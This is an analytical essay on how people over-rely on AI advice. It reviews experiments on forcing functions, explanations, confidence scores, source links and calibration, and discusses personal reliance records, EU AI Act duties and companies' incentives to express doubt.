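Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to slow people down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty judgements.

Before chatbots became common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to press a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

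As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, so they may be least useful for the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking.

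Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In another experiment, people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them least.

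People often over-rely on a fluent language model even when they answer the question themselves before seeing its advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered first, yet the control group followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Jones and colleagues' participants also answered first, and many still gave in to an assistant with a bad record. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice immediately, so over-reliance might have been even higher if participants hadn't answered first.

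A forced delay is also equally long whether or not the question matters. Someone who asks ten questions a day and waits 30 seconds for each answer loses about 30 hours a year. The traveller would gladly wait 30 seconds if doing so made her remember to call the consulate, but someone settling a pub quiz argument would probably switch to a faster chatbot.

### Explanations and confidence scores

In principle, an explanation lets people find the flaw in a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), using 308 people and eight two-option questions about obscure facts. An AI called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither.

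| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong.

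*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze meets that condition because people can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall, but a paragraph about an obscure fact doesn't, because readers would have to look up the fact to check it.

Explaining why the AI was uncertain did not help either. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read why the AI was more or less certain, for instance because two documents disagreed. Another read an ordinary justification of the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

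The explanations of uncertainty changed neither people's choices nor their confidence. People who read them used 71% of the right verdicts and 32% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% for people who got no explanation. People did respond to the certainty percentage, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But following it could not make anyone more accurate, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones.

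People who know a subject well seem to pay little attention to confidence scores. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The scores poorly predicted whether teams switched. An observer noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer, and confidence scores accounted for 2% of them.

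The teams were right to ignore the scores, because when the humans and the AIs disagreed, choosing by confidence was hardly better than tossing a coin. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the 16 systems in the tournament, so their scores were not comparable.

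### Cues that expose wrong answers

Most of these remedies changed how often people followed advice, but few clearly improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Richer displays had the same limitation in the used-car experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The remedies that did improve this ability mostly give people something to compare the answer with.

The best evidence is for links to sources. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The experiment was randomized and preregistered, and the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). Still, people who saw sources accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The links were real and mostly accurate; invented or irrelevant ones might have made wrong answers more convincing.

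Participants clicked on at least one source link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Clicking may not have caused all of that difference, because people who check sources may be more careful in other ways.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's agreement with the AI's wrong answers from 68% to 77%, and with its right answers from 73% to 80%. By these figures, adding the explanation would make people more accurate overall if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. That would favour adding explanations for most ordinary questions, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

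People may read more of the evidence if it is easier to reach. Warren and colleagues let participants open two evidence documents in the same window as each verdict, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants who got no explanation opened the documents more often than those who got one, which suggests that people treat an explanation as a substitute for reading the evidence. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. That 37-point gap is much wider than the five-point gap for Theta's answers with sources alone. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show that this access caused the wider gap. Participants could also choose to do more research without penalty, which made it easy to reject a doubtful verdict.

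Contradictions within an explanation can also help people notice a wrong answer. Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. People would not have this clue if a model explained its wrong answers fluently and consistently.

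In the quiz tournament, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players could check those clues against the question. But Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, though these features were weaker signs of a right answer than coherent reasoning.

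Another promising remedy is to describe where a model tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, these descriptions show people which answers to check. To write them, a developer has to test the model on the kinds of question people ask, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

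## What transparent reliance would require

Reliance is transparent when people can inspect what it rests on: how often the model is right at a given confidence, and how well their own choices to follow it have turned out. That would take five things:

1. calibration results for the product people use, broken down by subject and difficulty
2. a confidence signal with each answer that separates right answers from wrong ones
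3. evidence that readers can trace for each claim
4. a record of how the user's own past choices turned out
5. incentives and legal duties that lead companies to provide the rest

### Calibration results for the product people use

A chatbot could show these results when someone taps its stated confidence. The traveller would see that answers given at 98% confidence were right 82% of the time on recent test questions about travel rules. She would also see how many questions the developer used and which version of the chatbot it tested.

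Developers could supply most of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks in release reports already check whether each answer is right, so a developer would only need to record the model's confidence in it as well. Recent reports still leave calibration out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for it, and reviewers of scientific papers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method.

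In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) advise against relying on calibration error, because a low average error can hide poor discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. They recommend that researchers plot how many right answers a model must withhold to reach each error rate. A table of the accuracy and number of answers at each confidence level would show users both calibration and discrimination.

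A detailed table needs many test questions. A developer needs about 385 answers to measure an accuracy of 90% to within three points. A table with twenty subjects, three levels of difficulty and four levels of confidence has 240 groups, which would require 92,400 answers. In Sánchez's document audit, an answer cost between 5 and 81 cents, so a full run would cost roughly $4,000 to $75,000 for each version of the model. A large developer could easily afford that, but writing the questions would be harder, because they need reliable answers that the model has not seen in training. Two of Sánchez's 41 questions turned out to be defective.

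The tests also have to match how people use the product. When the models in that audit had to search the full archive instead of being given the right documents, Google's model fell from 85.2% to 67.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's fell only from 82.9% to 78.9%. The higher scores would mislead anyone who asked the same model to search a large folder. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to define a right answer for open-ended advice.

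A developer that chooses its own test questions can also make its model look well calibrated by picking the right mix of easy and hard ones. Outside auditors could prevent this by keeping their questions private and testing the chatbot with the same access ordinary customers have.

Publishing the results would help only if people understood them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask what a score of 85% on MMLU means to an everyday user and recommend simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. An experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* suggests that just telling people a system's overall accuracy can keep them from overestimating its confidence.

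### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

The traveller can't tell from overall results which of two answers to doubt if the model states the same confidence for both. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should provide measures of it, because people often trust a confident AI more even when it is wrong. They expect these measures to help people decide how much to trust an AI and how to combine its advice with their own judgement.

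Suppose a person who is right on 60% of questions alone can choose between two calibrated models. Model A is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Model B is right only 60% of the time, but it states 95% on half the questions and 25% on the other half. With Model A, the person does best by following every answer, and is right 70% of the time. With Model B, they can follow the confident answers and use their own judgement on the rest:

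$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

Model B, though less accurate, is more useful to this person if they do as well on the questions that are hard for it as on the others. Someone who is right less than 45% of the time on their own would be better off with Model A, because they know too little to improve on Model B's weak answers.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. Each worked with one of five simulated AIs.

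| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUROC) | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did as well with the AI that was right 55% of the time as with the best of the more accurate ones, and significantly better than with the other three. But they saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far higher than real models achieve. Yona and colleagues report values between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, and people who worked with an AI at 0.76 ended only two points higher than those whose AI gave useless confidence ratings.

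When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, having it decline to answer removes errors but also withholds many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, as the figures suggest, then on 1,000 questions it would go from 750 right and 250 wrong to 360 right and 50 wrong, so about 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

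Yona and colleagues suspect that this weakness is inherent and that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts. GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy, which is some evidence against their view. Astra apparently declined many questions it would have got wrong without withholding many right answers, though newly learned facts may have offset some of the right answers it did withhold.

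Instead of declining, a model could answer and express only as much confidence as it has internally. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty. The model would say "I am confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain" if it might give a conflicting one. They argue that this is more achievable than eliminating errors because the model only has to match its words to its internal confidence, which developers can measure.

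Faithful wording would not protect the traveller from an outdated visa rule that the model repeats every time. Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge can fix such mistakes. The traveller would still need the published results to know how often the model's confident answers are right.

She would also benefit from knowing why the model is unsure. If the answer depends on which passport she holds, she can add that detail. If the model may not have the current rule, she should call the consulate. Yona and colleagues want models to distinguish between these reasons, which a single percentage can't convey.

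Only developers can build this signal into a closed model. Training that rewards calibration provides part of it, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has the same goal. One obstacle is that written training examples go out of date as a model learns. An example that answers "I don't know" will train the model to express false uncertainty if it has since learned the fact.

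### Evidence for each claim

Suppose the model tells the traveller that she needs no transit visa for a stop of under 24 hours and links to the consulate's website. The link works and the page is about transit visas, but it does not support the answer, because the exemption covers only certain nationalities and hers is not among them.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "legitimacy laundering", because a document makes a conclusion seem authoritative without justifying it. They recommend that products show and date the exact passages an answer relies on, separate evidence from inference, and flag conflicting sources. The traveller would then see the sentence about nationalities and the page's date beside the claim, and could notice the mismatch herself.

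Showing the passage with the answer matters because most people in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta never opened a source link. Checking also then takes so little effort that the traveller should do it however confident the model sounds.

Sánchez calls a trace from one claim to its supporting document a "receipt". Someone with the documents but no access to the model should be able to work out which document supports each statement. In his audit, the models had to list their evidence files with every answer, which helps, but a reader would still have to find the relevant passage for each claim.

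Receipts help less when an answer combines many facts. If an answer rests on five claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being sound, there is only a 77% chance that all five are, so the reader has to check every one. In the full archive, the models in Sánchez's audit correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that required five. A receipt also can't reveal a document that the model never found, such as a newer version of the fund's rules.

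When a model searches for its answer, developers can show users the passages it retrieved, but there are no such passages when it answers from memory. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that methods for tracing an answer to training examples are less mature than methods for measuring calibration. Asking the model to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute, since it can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

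The source that an AI cites may also have been written by AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI agents to research, write and reorganise much of what people read, without constant human direction. They cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recently published US news articles. If one agent publishes a mistake and a second cites it, a reader who checks the second agent's source will find a page that supports the false claim.

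Marchal and colleagues therefore want agents to provide more than citations. An agent should be able to state what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. They also propose signed records of who or what produced a piece of content and on whose authority, though they acknowledge that such records could make surveillance easier. A reader may want to know whether a doctor or a machine wrote a medical article, but its author may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

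### A record of one's own choices

Even if people had good evidence for every claim, they would not know whether they tend to follow the right advice. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each uneventful use encourages people to rely on AI more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct this. The lawyer who stops checking citations after finding no errors in several briefs is building up this debt. Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate the idea with a sketched graph but have not measured the gap.

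A personal record could measure how well a user judges when to follow AI advice. A chatbot, an employer or an independent app would sample past advice, ask whether the user followed it, and later find out whether it was right. The sample would need extra cases of overridden advice, because most people override advice too rarely for a random sample to include many.

Suppose someone gets 1,000 pieces of checkable advice in a year, follows 900 and overrides 100, and the app checks 50 of each. It finds that 46 of the followed answers and 30 of the overridden ones were right. Scaled up to the whole year, the four counts are:

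| | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | 828 | 60 | 888 |
| **Advice was wrong** | 72 | 40 | 112 |

This person relied on the AI appropriately 868 times, fewer than the 888 they would have reached by following all of its advice. They followed 93% of the right advice but also 64% of the wrong advice. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 checks in each column, and the true share of wrong answers among those they followed could be from about 2% to 19%. Keeping the record would take five hours a year at three minutes a check.

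Mainstream chatbots don't seem to offer anything like this, but people can do part of it by hand. iatrox, which makes AI tools for medicine, suggests that users note the subject whenever an AI is wrong and, each week, check ten AI-generated claims from their notes against a trusted source. At that rate, someone could tell 80% accuracy from a claimed 90% in about seven weeks. But notes mostly contain claims the person accepted, so this method misses good advice they rejected.

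Ibrahim and colleagues explain that a full record is hard to build because the usual measures assume a person makes one decision about one answer that is either right or wrong. But in a long conversation, a model can influence how someone sees a problem before it recommends anything, and the person may accept half of an answer and rewrite the rest. They propose tracking reliance from turn to turn, measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, and comparing reliance with correctness in controlled studies that include deliberate errors.

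When advice has no agreed right answer, they would judge it by its outcome, such as whether the person achieved their goal days or weeks later. That makes it possible to study career advice, but it does not distinguish bad advice from bad luck. By their definition, someone who uses an AI's help with a job application and is not hired has relied on it too much, even if the application was excellent and another candidate was better. A product could report such outcomes separately from the four counts.

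The app would also need to check the model's advice against a source other than the same model, or it would miss the model's consistent errors. For a tax question, that source might be the tax assessment that arrives months later. Some advice will never have a result to check it against, and the app should show how much advice it left out for that reason.

A record of this kind would be highly sensitive because it would hold people's questions about their health, money and legal problems, together with an estimate of how easily a machine misleads them. An insurer, an advertiser or an opponent in court might want it. The app could reduce the risk by keeping the record on the user's device and deleting each question after updating the counts. But then the developer could not use the checked answers to improve its published calibration results.

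Employers could more easily record how well their staff rely on AI, because they often learn how decisions turn out. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who make important decisions with AI write down their reasons in their own words. If they also noted their own view before seeing the advice, the employer could later count how often they switched to a right answer after seeing it, and how often to a wrong one. But employers could also use the record to monitor staff, who might then follow the AI because doing so is easier to defend.

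### Scoring, leaderboards and the EU AI Act

Companies have little reason to pay for any of this while customers and leaderboards reward accuracy alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this compatible with adding calibration scores to leaderboards. The penalty encourages models to decline to answer when their confidence is low, while a calibration score rewards them for stating their confidence accurately.

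The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, already deals with accuracy and over-reliance, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into certain regulated products.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations that use them what accuracy to expect, how they measured it, and what could affect it. | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
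| Article 14 | Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can override it. | The same dates |
| Article 50 | Makers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from a 2026 amendment. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment postponed the rules on listed high-risk uses by 16 months, but did not change the duties on human oversight and left the disclosure rule in Article 50 in force. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

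Articles 13 and 14 would cover an AI tool that helps officials assess visa applications, but not an ordinary chatbot that answers general questions, like the one that tells the traveller whether she needs a visa. The Act does entitle her to know that she is talking to an AI, but she almost certainly knew that already.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act falls well short of transparent reliance. Article 13 requires information about accuracy but does not specifically require calibration. This information goes to the organisation using the system, such as a bank, not to the customer whose loan it decides on. Article 14 requires a design that lets people stay aware of over-reliance, but sets no maximum acceptable level. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't apply such rules effectively without precise ways to measure when over-reliance occurs.

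Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. A standard for Article 13 could require companies to report accuracy at each confidence level, and one for Article 14 could require them to report how often trained staff follow right and wrong advice. Both would add testing costs, which would burden a small company more than Google or OpenAI.

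### Whether better models will solve the problem

If models keep improving, people will meet fewer wrong answers, and this measurement may seem unnecessary. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. A user who used to check half its answers, and caught half its mistakes, was left with mistakes in 5% of answers. If they now check only one answer in 20, mistakes remain in 0.95%, so they are much better off despite having become careless.

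That gain lasts only if people keep using the model for the same things. If they give it decisions where a mistake does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per answer almost doubles. People tend to give better models such decisions and to ask them harder questions, on which overconfidence is more common.

Ibrahim and colleagues add that mistakes become harder to detect as a model's answers become more convincing. They also become harder to learn from. By the formula used earlier, a person needs to check 69 answers to tell 80% accuracy from 90%, but about 790 to tell 98% from 99%. Few people will check that many, so published results become more valuable as a model improves. For low-stakes questions, though, the objection is right, and people can rely on a model that is 99% accurate.

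### What people know about human experts

It may seem unfair to demand more of a chatbot than of human advisers. Patients don't ask a doctor for a calibration table, and most people never track how their accountant's advice turned out.

People have other grounds for relying on experts. Marchal and colleagues point to peer review, professional incentives to be truthful, and penalties for dishonesty. A doctor also needs a licence, works in a limited field, can refer a patient to a specialist, and may face consequences for a serious mistake. Yona and colleagues add that patients value a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess. Even with all this, experts can be badly overconfident too.

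Similar institutions could help people rely on AI without each user having to study calibration results. A developer might have to pass tests in a subject before offering advice on it, as Marchal and colleagues suggest, or pay for the harm that its wrong answers cause. But a licence covers a doctor for years, while a chatbot's developer may replace the model after a few months. A model's mistake can also reach millions of people at once.

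Calibration data are also much easier to collect for a model than for a doctor. A model can answer 92,400 test questions, which no doctor would do, for less than many companies spend on a single employee. It is therefore reasonable to ask for this evidence from AI and not from doctors.

### Hedging only where it helps

People learn to ignore warnings that come with every piece of advice. Yona and colleagues agree that a model that hedges everything doesn't help readers judge which answers to trust, even if the hedge matches its average error rate. They want the model to hedge only where it is unsure, for example by flagging one date in a report or one line of a program.

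This can work with models' current ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is right on 665 of the 700 answers where its confidence is high and on 185 of the other 300, which gives an AUROC of 0.77, in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues report. If it hedges only those 300, it leaves 70% of its answers unhedged and still flags 115 of its 150 mistakes (77%). A reader who checks only the hedged answers will look up 185 that were right and miss 35 mistakes among the rest.

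The value of that trade depends on the stakes. A chatbot could let people set how sure they need to be, so that someone settling a pub quiz argument would see hardly any hedges, while the traveller would see one on every answer the model was less than 90% sure of. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated for the subject.

### Whether companies will sell doubt

Fregosi and colleagues found that people rate confident advice as more useful, and people were less willing to use a search engine that hedged in the first person. A company whose chatbot honestly expresses doubt may therefore lose customers to one whose chatbot doesn't. Yona and colleagues reply that hedges can be brief and don't belong in creative work. That would make hedging less annoying, but a chatbot with brief hedges could still lose customers to one with none.

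Customers penalize models for expressing doubt partly because they can't tell what the doubt means. Without published accuracy results, a model that expresses uncertainty looks less capable than one that is equally uncertain but doesn't show it. If people could see that the first model's confident answers were right 97% of the time and the second's only 82%, some would pay more for the first. Companies already advertise hallucination rates, though they define them inconsistently, which suggests that they will compete on reliability when there is a number to compare.

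Businesses are the most likely to pay for calibration results first. Sánchez points out that a portfolio manager, not the model, is accountable for a decision based on the model's answer. A bank can refuse to buy a system without calibration results and test the results on its own files. People who use a free chatbot lack that bargaining power, and the Act's rules on accuracy and over-reliance don't apply to the general advice they get. For them, outside testers would probably have to publish results, or a new law would have to require publication.
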